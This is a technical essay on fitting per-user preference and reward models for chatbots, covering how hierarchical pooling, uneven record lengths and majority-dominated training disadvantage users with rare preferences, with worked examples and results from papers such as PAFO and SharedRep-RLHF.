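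*Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a fictional example in which a treatment has an effect of 5 in three clusters of 10 people and an effect of 1 in three clusters of 100. The average effect is 1.4 if every person counts equally and 3 if every cluster does. Both averages are correct, and which one to use depends on whether the question is about people or clusters.

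Weighting each comparison equally fits a chatbot to the average choice rather than the average person, which would require weighting each user equally. Weighting by comparison is the default, so a developer may adopt this target without meaning to. It may be the better method for a developer who wants to maximise the number of suitable responses, if people who make more comparisons also use the chatbot more. Weighting by user is better if each person's experience should count equally.

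Record length is likely to be informative about a user's preferences. In dental research, patients with fewer remaining teeth tend to have worse ones, as Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014) note in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*. Similarly, people who dislike a chatbot's usual responses may leave early. Short records would then over-represent the preferences that the chatbot serves badly, and weighting every comparison equally would give those preferences little influence.

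A standard hierarchical model does not remove this bias. Suppose nine in ten users leave two observations each and have an average weight of 0 on some feature, and the rest leave 100 each and have an average weight of 2. The average weight is 0.2 across users and 1.7 across observations. With s² = 4 and t² = 1, the hierarchical model estimates a population mean of 0.49, which matches neither average. Adding more users in the same proportions would reduce the uncertainty around this estimate but would not bring it closer to the true mean across users.

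The error also affects estimates for individual users. A light user's two observations get a third of the weight, so the estimate for an average light user is 0.32 (two thirds of 0.49), when the true value is 0.

Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014) review the available remedies in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*. In models where clusters differ only in their baseline, informative cluster size causes little bias in the other estimates. But in preference models, users differ in the weights themselves, and the bias in those weights can be large.

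If the developer needs only an average across users, weighting each observation by 1/n removes the bias. To estimate individuals, the developer can let the prior mean depend on record length, much as Allenby and Rossi let it depend on age. In the example, light users would then start from 0 and heavy users from 2. A more elaborate method models preferences and record length together. According to Seaman and colleagues, all such corrections make estimates less precise if record length does not matter, so it makes sense to check first whether light and heavy users' estimated weights differ on average.

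New users pose a further difficulty because nobody knows how long their records will become. Someone with two comparisons may be about to leave or may go on to make 100. That user's prior should therefore come from everyone who made at least two comparisons, including those who made many more. People who left before making any comparisons have no records, so no weighting can represent them.

### Accuracy for active and inactive users

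A recommender's accuracy can depend heavily on the length of a user's record. Salakhutdinov and Mnih's probabilistic version of matrix factorization represents each user and film as a set of numbers, with a normal prior centred on zero. For users with fewer than five ratings, its predictions were practically no better than each film's average rating. The prior kept these users close to the average user, so the model barely personalized their predictions.

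A new version of the model, called constrained matrix factorization, changes the prior mean for each user. It gives each film a second list of numbers, averages these lists over the films a user has rated, and adds the result to the user's own numbers. People who have rated similar films therefore start from similar estimates, whatever ratings they gave. This improved predictions considerably for users with few ratings and made little difference for users with many.

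The list of films a person had rated improved predictions even without the ratings. Salakhutdinov and Mnih tested this on 50,000 additional users whose ratings they discarded. The root mean squared error, a measure of the typical error in stars, was 1.051, compared with 1.073 for predicting each film's average rating. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent is the list of prompts a user has written, which grows even if the user never compares two responses. A developer could use that list to set the prior mean in the same way, though prompts may reveal less about a person's preferences than their choice of films does.

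Severinski and Salakhutdinov later measured how the error varied with record length on MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings from one to five stars. They fitted the model by sampling, with and without information about which films each user had rated.

| Ratings by the user | Error without the list of films | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 0.912 | 0.904 |
| 26–71 | 0.867 | 0.861 |
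| 72–146 | 0.856 | 0.849 |
| 147–171 | 0.851 | 0.846 |
| 172–301 | 0.819 | 0.816 |
| 302–484 | 0.828 | 0.824 |
| 485–829 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| 830 or more | 0.748 | 0.747 |

With the list of films, the error was 17 per cent lower for the most active users than for the least active. Some of that difference may come from the users rather than the amount of data, since people who rate hundreds of films may also rate more predictably. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to shorten the active users' records and measure the error again.

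The overall error of 0.841 mostly reflects predictions for active users. About half of the test ratings came from users with more than 301 ratings, although three quarters of all users had 208 or fewer. Better predictions for a small group of active users can therefore lower the overall error without helping most users.

### What minimum-record filters remove

Every MovieLens user in that study had at least 20 ratings, while the median on Epinions was 3. Adding individual taste to a model that used only each user's and each item's average level reduced the error by about 7 per cent on MovieLens but had almost no effect on Epinions. Short user records are not the only explanation, because most Epinions items also had very few ratings. Still, a developer who had seen only the MovieLens result would greatly overestimate how much the same method helps on sparse data.

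Salakhutdinov and Mnih criticised removing users with few ratings, because excluding the hardest cases makes results look better. Even a low minimum can exclude many people. *IMP* (2010), which tests algorithms for filling in missing ratings, used a sample of about 7,250 Netflix users. Requiring at least three ratings per user and per film left 5,017, removing about three in ten.

Studies of reward models often set a much higher minimum record length. Cai and colleagues required at least six dialogues per person, which excluded about 200 of the people recruited for PRISM. Since PRISM asked each person for six conversations, this filter removed those who did not finish. If they stopped because the models' responses did not suit them, excluding them leaves a group that is easier to serve.

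The Reddit TL;DR experiment included only annotators with at least 50 annotations and cut their training records to equal length. The shortened records still come from experienced annotators, not casual visitors. Because the records are equally long, the experiment cannot show what happens when one user supplies most of the comparisons.

Unequal records could also undermine Cai and colleagues' emphasis on hard-to-learn users, because they sum each user's loss over that user's comparisons. Suppose one user has 90 comparisons with an average loss of 0.5, and another has 4 with an average loss of 0.9. The totals are 45 and 3.6. With their usual settings and a threshold halfway between these totals, the multiplier is almost 1 for the first user and almost 0 for the second. Training would then nearly ignore the second user, even though the model predicts that user's choices worse. Using each user's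 average loss would prevent this. The problem would hardly show in their Reddit TL;DR experiment, where every training record has the same length.

The more recent *Personalized RewardBench* has no such minimum. It contains only one test question per user and up to ten of that user's earlier questions, so its creators had to adapt methods designed for several comparisons per person. The next table averages the results over its 2,830 examples.

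| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete pooling | 59% |
| PAL | 50% |
| SynthesizeMe | 60% |
| VPL | 65% |
| GPO | 65% |
| Skywork-Reward V2 (8 billion parameters), with no information about the user | 69% |

VPL and GPO beat complete pooling by more than 5 points, but a pre-trained model given no information about the users beat both, so the pooled model was a weak baseline. The benchmark's preferences come from written criteria, so it also does not show how well these methods predict the choices of real people who have made one or two comparisons.

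Developers can include users with very short records in their own tests by measuring accuracy across the group, since one person's record is too short to give a meaningful figure. A user with a single comparison can test the starting estimate, and a user with two can supply one for fitting and one for testing. With 1,000 users who each left two comparisons, the group's accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, small enough to detect a method that does clearly worse than complete pooling on the shortest records.

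## How pooling moves unusual preferences toward the majority

Partial pooling can affect users unequally even when all their records are the same length. Shrinkage moves each user's estimate the same fraction of the way toward the population average, so the estimates for the most unusual users move furthest.

### Error and distance from the average

In the earlier example, with a noise variance of 4 and a variance of 1 across users, a record of four observations got a weight of 0.5. The expected squared error, also 0.5, was an average over all users. For a user whose true value is d standard deviations from the mean, the estimate is on average d/2 too close to the mean, which adds 0.25d² to the expected squared error. Noise in the record adds another 0.25.

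| Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | Complete pooling | Partial pooling | No pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1.73 | 3 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.50 | 1 |

A user 3 standard deviations from the mean has an expected squared error of 2.5 with partial pooling and 1 without it. For a user d standard deviations from the mean, the two methods do equally well when 0.25 + 0.25d² = 1, which gives d = √3, or about 1.73. About 8 per cent of a normal population is further from the mean than that. Pooling halves the average error across all users, but it makes the estimates for these users worse, and they account for about 24 per cent of the total error under pooling.

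### Nine in ten against one in ten

The example assumes that preferences follow a normal distribution. The harm can be greater when a small group wants the opposite of what everyone else wants. Suppose 90 per cent of users have a value of +1 for long responses and 10 per cent have a value of −1, with the same noise variance of 4. A developer who fits a normal prior to this population would get the following result:

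1. The population mean is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.
2. Every squared value is 1, so the variance across users is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.
3. The mean therefore counts for as much as 4/0.36 = 11.1 observations, and a record of n observations gets a weight of w = n/(n + 11.1).
4. A typical minority user, whose observations average −1, gets an estimate of −w + 0.8(1 − w), or 0.8 − 1.8w.
5. This is negative only if w is above 0.444, which takes 9 observations.

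Until the ninth observation, the estimate has the wrong sign, and the chatbot gives long responses to someone who wants short ones.

If the developer knows that there are two groups, the prior can include both. The odds that a new user belongs to the majority start at 9 to 1. Under the two normal distributions, an observation of x multiplies these odds by e^(x/2), so each observation of −1 multiplies them by 0.61. The odds fall to 1.22 to 1 after four such observations and to 0.74 to 1 after five, when the estimate becomes negative.

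| Observations averaging −1 | Estimate with a normal prior | Estimate with a two-group prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.24 | −0.15 |
| 9 | −0.01 | −0.82 |
| 20 | −0.36 | −1.00 |

Both priors have the correct mean and variance. The normal prior is slower because a value of −1 is 3 standard deviations below the mean (1.8/0.6). About one user in 740 would be that far below the mean in a normal population, but here one in ten is. The difference between the priors grows as the minority gets smaller. If only 1 per cent of users had a value of −1, it would take 99 observations to estimate the right sign for a typical user in that group with a normal prior, and 10 with a two-group prior.

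The two-group prior, however, assumes that no user falls between the groups. A user whose true value is 0, and whose observations average 0, would therefore keep an estimate of 0.8 no matter how long the record became. With the normal prior, the estimate would approach 0. A continuous range usually described Allenby and Rossi's customers better, so a developer needs evidence that groups exist before building them into the prior.

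### Three causes of the same symptom

A model may predict a minority user's choices badly because its prior is strong, because it lacks a shared feature that matters to this user, or because common preferences dominated the training of its shared parts. All three produce low per-user accuracy, but they need different remedies.

| Cause | As the user's own record grows | What else changes the error |
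|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | The error falls | It is larger for users further from the mean |
| Missing shared feature | The error levels off and stays | Adding the feature removes it |
| Training dominated by common preferences | The error falls little if the shared parts stay fixed | It follows how rare the preference is among training users |

With a strong prior, the estimate for the user 3 standard deviations from the mean falls short by 1.5 on average after four observations, but by only 0.3 after 36. The error eventually disappears unless the prior rules out the user's true value, as the two-group prior does.

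A missing feature causes error that more observations can't remove. Suppose it makes the estimates wrong by 1 for the earlier user who wants cited sources. If that user is otherwise typical, the expected squared error would fall from 1.5 after four observations to 1.1 after 36, but never below 1.

An inconsistent user also produces a floor, so the developer should rule out inconsistency before looking for a missing feature.

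Training dominated by the majority's data is harder to identify as a cause of error, because a strong prior also produces larger errors for rarer preferences. Separating the two requires comparing users who have long records, for which the prior hardly matters, and who are equally consistent. If accuracy still falls as preferences become rarer, the cause is probably the parts of the model that all users share.

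*PAFO* reports that three personalisation methods, P-RLHF, VPL and GPO, were more accurate for simulated users whose preferences were more widely shared. Each PersonalLLM user supplied the same number of samples, so unequal record length cannot explain the result. The paper's explanation is that common preferences contribute more frequent and more consistent adjustments during training. Further training a personalised model on minority users alone raised accuracy for those users by 13 to 16 points, so the network could represent their preferences much better than it had after ordinary training.

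The causes can also occur together. A network may lack a feature because few training users cared about it, as may have happened with the eighth PersonalLLM user. In that case, more comparisons from that user would make little difference, but more training users with the same preference would help. If adding those users didn't help either, the model might have too few features, or its input might lack the necessary information.

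A developer can separate the causes by experimenting on a few unusual users who agree to supply long records:

1. Measure how often each user repeats a choice, to estimate the highest accuracy any model could reach.
2. Hold the shared parts fixed, fit the user's own weights to 5, 20 and 100 comparisons, and test each version on the same held-out choices. A steady rise in accuracy suggests that the prior was too strong for the shorter records.
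3. If accuracy levels off well below the ceiling, retrain the shared parts with more comparisons from similar users. An improvement on the original user's held-out choices points to dominated training.
4. If accuracy still does not improve, look for a feature that the model lacks.

#### A result in the other direction

A personalised model can be about as accurate for small groups as for large ones. Zhang and colleagues sorted PRISM users into a few large clusters and many small ones. P-GenRM's accuracy was 65.32 per cent when every sample counted equally and 65.21 per cent when every cluster did. These averages would differ more if accuracy rose steadily with cluster size.

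This is encouraging because the choices came from real people. But the clusters are based on P-GenRM's own descriptions of what users wanted. If it missed a rare preference, it may have placed that user in a cluster of people with more ordinary tastes. Equal averages can also hide very low accuracy in some small clusters if accuracy is unusually high in others.

### Mainstream bias in recommender systems

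Recommender systems tend to serve users with common tastes better, which researchers call "mainstream bias". In *Leave No User Behind*, Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2021) describe non-mainstream users as people who choose items that few others look at, or who dislike what most people like. Collaborative filtering has trouble finding users similar to them, so it predicts their ratings from people with different tastes. Mainstream users also supply many ratings that agree with one another, and these ratings have the most influence on the numbers the model learns to describe users and items.

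*Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) adds that niche users may be less active or show their preferences less clearly. A user with rare tastes can therefore also have a short record. In ordinary usage data, low accuracy for such a user could come from a strong prior, from training dominated by the majority, or from both, and the accuracy figure alone is not enough to tell which.

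Li, Urbano and Hanjalic tested whether more information about each user would help. They used Amazon ratings of videos and music, and beer ratings from the website BeerAdvocate, with at least five ratings per user. They compared matrix factorization with DeepCoNN, a neural network that also uses the text of reviews. The table gives the root mean squared error on a five-star scale.

| Dataset | Users | Matrix factorization | DeepCoNN |
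|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 5,130 | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Music | 5,541 | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| Beer | 3,703 | 1.04 | 0.67 |

DeepCoNN improved predictions most for the users whom matrix factorization had served worst. Some of that improvement would happen by chance, because users selected for high errors tend to have lower ones on a second attempt. The researchers retrained matrix factorization to measure this effect, and DeepCoNN improved on the retrained model too, probably because reviews contain information about taste that star ratings leave out. However, DeepCoNN is also a different kind of model, which may explain some of the improvement.

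DeepCoNN condenses a user's reviews into a short list of numbers. A modified version, meant to preserve more of what was distinctive about each user, also had to reconstruct the reviews from that list. This requirement discourages the model from discarding information that is useful for only a few people.

Li, Urbano and Hanjalic ranked users by their error under DeepCoNN to see who benefited. The best-served 10 per cent saw no statistically significant change. Typical errors fell by 0.006 to 0.027 stars for the middle 80 per cent but rose by 0.012 to 0.031 stars for the worst-served 10 per cent. The researchers consider this increase acceptable because these users are hard to satisfy with any form of collaborative filtering. But a developer may want to protect these users in particular, and the changes for everyone else were small.

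A person can have a high error without having unusual tastes. *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* reports that the quality of a user's recommendations identifies niche users better than an explicit measure of how mainstream they are. Using recommendation quality this way is practical for finding people who need help, but it can't test whether people with unusual tastes get worse recommendations, because it defines them by the recommendations they get. It would also classify someone with ordinary tastes as a niche user if they rated films carelessly.

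### Reward models and demographic groups

Demographic audits of reward models measure a different kind of inequality. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared nine public reward models with PRISM participants' ratings. They turned each participant's ratings into pairs and calculated how often a reward model ranked a pair in the same order as the participant. For each attribute, such as age or religion, they then subtracted the lowest group's agreement rate from the highest group's.

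The table gives the range of these differences across the nine models and the number of PRISM participants in the smallest group compared.

| Attribute | Difference in agreement, in percentage points | Participants in the smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 20 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 95 |
| Employment | 1.3–5.3 | 43 |
| Marital status | 2.0–7.3 | 21 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 | 3 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 43 |
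| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 5 |
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 3 |

Religion shows the largest differences but also has some of the smallest groups, including three Sikh and five Hindu participants. Even 100 independent pairs would give a group's agreement rate a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and pairs from the same three people are not independent. Comparing the highest and lowest of many groups further exaggerates chance differences.

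Location provides better evidence because every group has at least 43 people. The differences between locations were statistically significant for eight of the nine models. But the test treats pairs as independent, so the extremely small p-values make the differences look more certain than they are.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, and had a reward model score the answers. Answers written as a non-religious person scored higher on average than those written as a member of any religion, and answers written as a non-binary person scored lower than those written as a man or a woman. These results show how the reward model scores GPT-4o's impression of each group, but the group's actual members might not give those answers or prefer to read them.

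Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven reward models on 493 questions from US opinion surveys. For each question, Elle converted a model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and compared them with the percentages of people in each of 60 groups who chose those answers. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was as high as 0.91 among income groups but only 0.30 among ethnic groups. Choosing a better reward model could therefore improve the match for most groups and still leave many of the same groups at the bottom of the ranking.

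Elle found the closest match with people in the American South with less formal education, and people with incomes below $30,000 also ranked well, though neither group is usually thought of as dominant. One possible technical explanation is that if a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, the resulting percentages are nearly equal, and these match a divided group better than a united one.

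Both audits tested pooled reward models that receive no information about the user, so they show where complete pooling serves groups unequally, but not how much partial pooling would increase or reduce that inequality. Li, Fang and colleagues suggest that uneven recruitment of annotators caused the differences, but they could not test this because public preference data rarely records who made each choice.

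Being a minority user in the sense used here is also different from belonging to a demographic minority. Someone from a small religious group may want exactly the responses most people want, and someone from the largest group may have very rare preferences. An audit by demographic group would miss the person with rare preferences, because the largest group's average would look good.

### When pooling helps unusual users too

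The alternative for a minority user is seldom a perfect individual estimate. With a very short record, a model fitted to that record alone may be even worse than one that relies heavily on other people. Under a normal prior, partial pooling gives a lower expected squared error for anyone closer to the mean than

√(2 + s²/(nt²))

standard deviations. The next table again uses a noise variance s² of 4 and a variance across users t² of 1.

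| Observations | Pooling does harm beyond | Share of users harmed | Error for a user 2 standard deviations out, pooled | Same user, not pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 standard deviations | 1% | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 8% | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 1.53 | 13% | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 36 | 1.45 | 15% | 0.13 | 0.11 |

With one observation per user, pooling helps about 99 per cent of users. It helps even the user 2 standard deviations from the mean, who is more unusual than about 95 per cent of people. For this user, pooling makes no difference at two observations and is slightly harmful after that. As records grow, pooling harms a larger share of users, but it harms each of them less.

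The argument for pooling is stronger for comparisons than for direct measurements, because when a model is fitted to one user's data alone, a few identical choices can make a weight grow without limit. Cai and colleagues' results on PRISM are consistent with the argument. Meta-learning was slightly more accurate than separately fitted weights, even when each method was judged on the tenth of unseen users it served worst.

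Minority users also gain more when partial pooling replaces complete pooling. In the example with four observations, partial pooling is more accurate for anyone more than 0.58 standard deviations from the mean. For the user 3 standard deviations out, it reduces the error from 9 to 2.5.

However, a lower squared error does not always mean a better response. In the population where one user in ten has a value of −1, pooling with the normal prior lowers a minority user's expected squared error after one observation from 4 to 2.75. But if the chatbot has to choose between a long response and a short one, only the sign of the estimate matters. The table shows how often the sign is right.

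| Method | Majority users, 1 observation | Minority users, 1 observation | Majority users, 9 observations | Minority users, 9 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 69% | 69% | 93% | 93% |
| Normal prior | Over 99% | Under 1% | Over 99% | 51% |
| Two-group prior | Over 99% | 4% | 99% | 78% |

With one observation, either form of pooling gives about 90 per cent of all users the right kind of response, compared with 69 per cent for separate estimates. Nearly all the users who get the wrong kind with pooling are minority users. For them, a separate estimate is right more often at both record lengths, even though its squared error is higher after one observation. The reply that pooling helps minority users is therefore correct about the size of the error, but pooling can still make the chatbot choose the wrong kind of response for them more often.

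## Protecting users with unusual preferences

If a strong prior distorts the estimates for users with unusual preferences, the developer can limit how far the prior moves an estimate. If the model lacks a feature it needs to represent those preferences, the developer can add it, and if common preferences dominate training, the developer can change how the shared parts of the model learn. Most of these remedies reduce accuracy somewhat for other users, and the wrong one can do so without helping the users it was meant to protect.

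### Limiting the pull of the prior

A limited-translation estimator caps how far shrinkage can move an estimate from the user's own average. The developer calculates the shrunken estimate as usual. If it is more than a fixed distance from that average, they move it back to that distance. Efron and Morris first proposed such rules as a compromise between relying on the prior and relying on the user's record.

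Efron and Morris later tried the cap on the baseball players. On their transformed scale, Roberto Clemente's early average of .400 becomes −1.35, and the group average is −3.28. Ordinary shrinkage moves his score 79 per cent of the way to the group average, or 1.52, which gives −2.87, a predicted average of .290. Capping the move at 0.68 gives −2.03, or .351, much closer to the .346 he went on to hit.

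The cap changed the estimates for seven of the 18 players. It lowered the worst possible expected error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the raw average, and kept 80 per cent of the expected saving in total error. In that season's data, the total error of the raw averages was 3.0 times that of the capped estimates, 3.5 times that of ordinary shrinkage, and 3.9 times that of estimates with a slightly looser cap.

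The drawback of the cap is that it can preserve the effect of bad luck as if it were a real difference. Thurman Munson, for example, started poorly but then hit .316. The cap kept his estimate closer to his poor start, at .218 instead of .244.

The same rule works for users. In the earlier example, each user has four observations, the noise variance is 4 and the variance across users is 1, so a user's own average has a standard error of 1. The table gives the expected squared error if no estimate may move by more than one standard error.

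| Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | Partial pooling | Partial pooling with a cap | No pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.78 | 1 |
| Average over all users | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1 |

With the cap, the expected error never exceeds 2, however unusual the user is. The cap also makes errors slightly larger for typical users. Halving it would lower the maximum expected error to 1.25 but raise the average to 0.64.

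The cap also helps when a small group wants the opposite of everyone else. In the earlier population with a 90 to 10 split, with a cap of one standard error, the estimate for a typical minority user has the right sign from the fifth observation instead of the ninth. After five observations, the cap raises the share of minority users whose estimates have the right sign from 19 to 55 per cent, and lowers the majority's share from 99.9 to 98.3 per cent.

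#### Heavy-tailed and mixture priors

A developer can get similar protection by using a heavy-tailed prior, which gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does and so pulls extreme records less strongly toward the population mean. Suppose a user's average is 10 above the population mean, with a standard error of 1. A normal prior with a variance of 1 moves the estimate 5 toward that mean. A double-exponential prior with the same variance moves it 1.4, and would move it the same amount if the average were 20 above the mean, so it acts much like a cap on the adjustment. A Cauchy prior, which has still heavier tails, moves it only about 0.2.

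Priors with very heavy tails are risky when the data are comparisons. For the user who chose the longer response three times out of three, a Cauchy prior limits the weight so little that its posterior mean is infinite. The double-exponential prior avoids this problem.

A mixture prior, such as the earlier two-group prior, describes the population as several groups. The two-group prior's main defect is that it can't represent users who fall between the groups, and letting values vary within each group largely fixes this. If each group has a variance of 0.25, the estimate for a user whose observations average 0 is 0.25 after 36 observations and keeps falling toward 0, instead of staying at 0.8. The estimate for a typical minority user still has the right sign from the fifth observation onward.

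To use a prior that divides users into groups, the developer has to know roughly where the groups are and how common each one is. If the prior includes a group that does not exist, the model will sometimes assign ordinary users to it after a few misleading choices. A cap or a heavy-tailed prior is safer when there is no clear evidence of groups.

### Supplying a missing feature

A weaker prior cannot help a user whose preference the model has no feature for. The developer can allow the model more features, but also needs enough raters who hold the rare preference. If one user in 1,000 wants responses that cite sources, a random sample of 60 raters has about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one such person, and the developer would need about 10,000 raters to expect ten. Asking possible raters a screening question and recruiting more of those with rare preferences costs less.

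Recruiting this way distorts the population prior. If half the raters in the two-group example came from the minority, the estimated population mean would be 0 instead of 0.8, and most new users would start from a worse estimate. The developer can learn the features from the enlarged sample but should weight the raters by how common their preferences are among users when estimating the prior.

A new feature may also need a new prior. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a value of 3 for cited sources and everyone else has 0, so the variance across users is 0.009. With a noise variance of 4, a normal prior has the weight of about 445 observations. A user with 20 observations averaging 3 therefore gets an estimate of only 0.13, even though the model includes the right feature. If the prior could move the estimate at most one standard error from the user's own average, the estimate would be 2.55.

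Extra features can make predictions less accurate for other users because the model has to estimate more weights from the same short records. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) varied the number of features shared by a simulated majority and minority that wanted different things from film reviews. The minority's average score was highest with 32 features, whether it supplied 1 or 20 per cent of the data. But two features gave a better balance between the groups, and the researchers used two in their main test.

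### Giving rare preferences more influence in training

If common preferences dominate the shared parts, the simplest remedy is to multiply the loss on minority users' comparisons by a factor above 1. When minority users supply 15 per cent of the data, a factor of 1.3 raises their share of the total weight to 19 per cent, and a factor of 5.7 would give the two groups equal weight.

Unequal weights make estimates of what the groups have in common less precise. If the weights differ by a factor of 1.3, the loss is equivalent to discarding about 1 per cent of the data, rising to about half at a factor of 5.7.

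#### How PAFO works

*PAFO* tries to help minority users without this cost by training a separate model for each group and then combining what they have learned:

1. Train a personalised reward model on everybody's comparisons. Its input includes a learned embedding for each user and some of that user's past preferred responses.
2. Copy the model and train each copy further on one minority group. These copies are the minority specialists, and the original model serves as the majority's specialist.
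3. Start a final model from one of the minority specialists, and train it on everybody's comparisons. For each comparison, it learns both from the user's actual choice and from the probability that the specialist for that user's group gives to the choice.
4. Use only the final model, which does not need to know a user's group.

The third step is distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's predictions. Choosing the specialist by group matters because a model trained to reproduce the predictions of the majority's model would learn the wrong preferences for minority users.

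*PAFO* tests this on two simulated populations. The first has 100 PersonalLLM users, with 20 comparisons each for training and another 20 for testing. The minority is the 15 users whose choices the fewest other users would share. The second has 500 users and uses DSP, a dataset with responses in several styles. Of these users, 60 per cent want an academic style and 25 per cent a business style. Three minority groups of 5 per cent each want a literary, an entertaining and a plain style respectively.

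The table shows accuracy in per cent. P-RLHF is the personalised model from the first step, and the three methods below it build on that model. Regularisation adds a penalty for treating users unequally.

| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
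| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Regularisation | 71.3 | 90.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 |
| Reweighting | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

GPO's accuracy on PersonalLLM averaged 81 per cent, but it was 89 per cent for majority users and only 34 per cent for minority users, which is worse than guessing. GPO does not always do poorly for minority users, as it predicted one such user's choices well in Dong and colleagues' experiments, where it had far more data.

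PAFO had the highest minority accuracy on both datasets, exceeding complete pooling by 18.3 points on PersonalLLM and 43.0 on DSP. P-RLHF alone achieved most of that gain, improving on complete pooling by 13.7 and 38.2 points. Compared with P-RLHF, reweighting added 3 points on each dataset and PAFO added nearly 5. On PersonalLLM, PAFO made 5 more correct predictions out of 300 than reweighting, too few to show that PAFO is better.

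The stronger case for PAFO comes from DSP, where reweighting lowered the majority's accuracy by 2 points compared with P-RLHF and PAFO did not. But PAFO's majority accuracy was no better than that of complete pooling. The experimenters also tried only mild reweighting, with factors from 1.1 to 1.3, and reported the one that best preserved majority accuracy. A larger factor might have helped the minority more, while lowering majority accuracy further.

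The specialists raised accuracy for minority users by 13 to 16 points, but at the majority's expense: majority accuracy fell to 74.5 per cent on PersonalLLM and 49.4 per cent on DSP. The final model, distilled to serve everyone, kept about a third of the minority gain. Continuing to train the minority specialist on actual choices, without distillation, gave minority accuracy of 73.7 per cent on PersonalLLM, close to PAFO's, but only 67.4 per cent on DSP.

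*PAFO* argues that distillation moves the model in a direction that helps every group. The argument assumes that the specialist always gives a user's actual choice at least as high a probability as the final model does. A specialist trained on a few inconsistent users will not always meet that condition.

#### What the simulated users leave untested

Training requires group labels, although the final model does not. For PersonalLLM, the experimenters identified the minority users from each simulated user's true weights, which determine how that user would judge everyone else's comparisons. Real users seldom judge the same pairs, so a developer would have to estimate these judgments with a model that may already be wrong about minority users. PAFO improved on P-RLHF whether the minority was 10, 15 or 20 per cent of users, so the exact boundary may not matter much, but this comparison did not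 test the effect of incorrect labels.

The test also has the usual limits of simulated users. They never contradict themselves, and most of the PersonalLLM choices are obvious. The users in the test had also supplied training data, so the results do not show how well PAFO serves a minority user who joins after training.

### Optimising for the worst-served group

Reweighting requires the developer to choose a factor, whereas a worst-group objective directs training to whichever group currently does worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses such an objective to train the chatbot itself. The method fits a separate reward model for each group, then trains the chatbot to maximize the lowest of the groups' average rewards, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot.

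Suppose one chatbot would give the majority an average reward of 0.9 and the minority 0.3, while another would give them 0.7 and 0.6. If nine users in ten belong to the majority, the first has the higher overall average, 0.84 against 0.69. The second scores higher on the worst-group objective because its lower group average is 0.6 instead of 0.3. Choosing the second reduces the majority's average reward by 0.2, and the reduction would be the same if the minority were only one user in a thousand.

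Chakraborty and colleagues can find the groups without labels by using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning each person to the reward model that best explains their choices and refitting each model to the people assigned to it. The assignments are reliable only if each person has made enough choices.

Rewards are also hard to compare between groups. The Bradley-Terry rule uses only the differences between scores, so one group's scores could all be 10 higher for no reason, and that group would then probably never count as the worst-served. The developer therefore has to set a common zero, for example by making the original chatbot's responses average zero for every group. The scale matters too, because a group with strong preferences will have larger differences in score.

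#### When the minority is too small for its own model

Training a separate reward model for each group pools no data between groups, so a small group's model has little to learn from. If 1 per cent of 10,000 comparisons come from a minority, its reward model has only 100 comparisons, and its error will be roughly ten times as large as with all 10,000. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the method of Chakraborty and colleagues served the majority and minority about equally well only once the minority reached about 20 per cent.

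As an alternative, Mukherjee and colleagues propose SharedRep-RLHF, which keeps the worst-group objective but learns shared features from everyone's comparisons. Only the weights on those features are specific to each group, and they are non-negative and add up to 1, as in LoRe. The majority's choices between shorter and longer responses, for instance, then help to estimate the minority's reward too.

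The paper's error bound for each group depends on the total number of comparisons, not on how many that group supplied. A group with no comparisons would get the same guarantee, even though no data would determine its weights, so the bound looks too optimistic and the experiments are better evidence.

In the film-review test, the majority wanted concise text, while the minority cared mostly about positive sentiment and somewhat about concision. The second test used school mathematics problems. Both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted short solutions and the minority wanted detailed step-by-step ones. The table gives the minority's average score.

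| Minority share of the data | Film reviews, separate models | Film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
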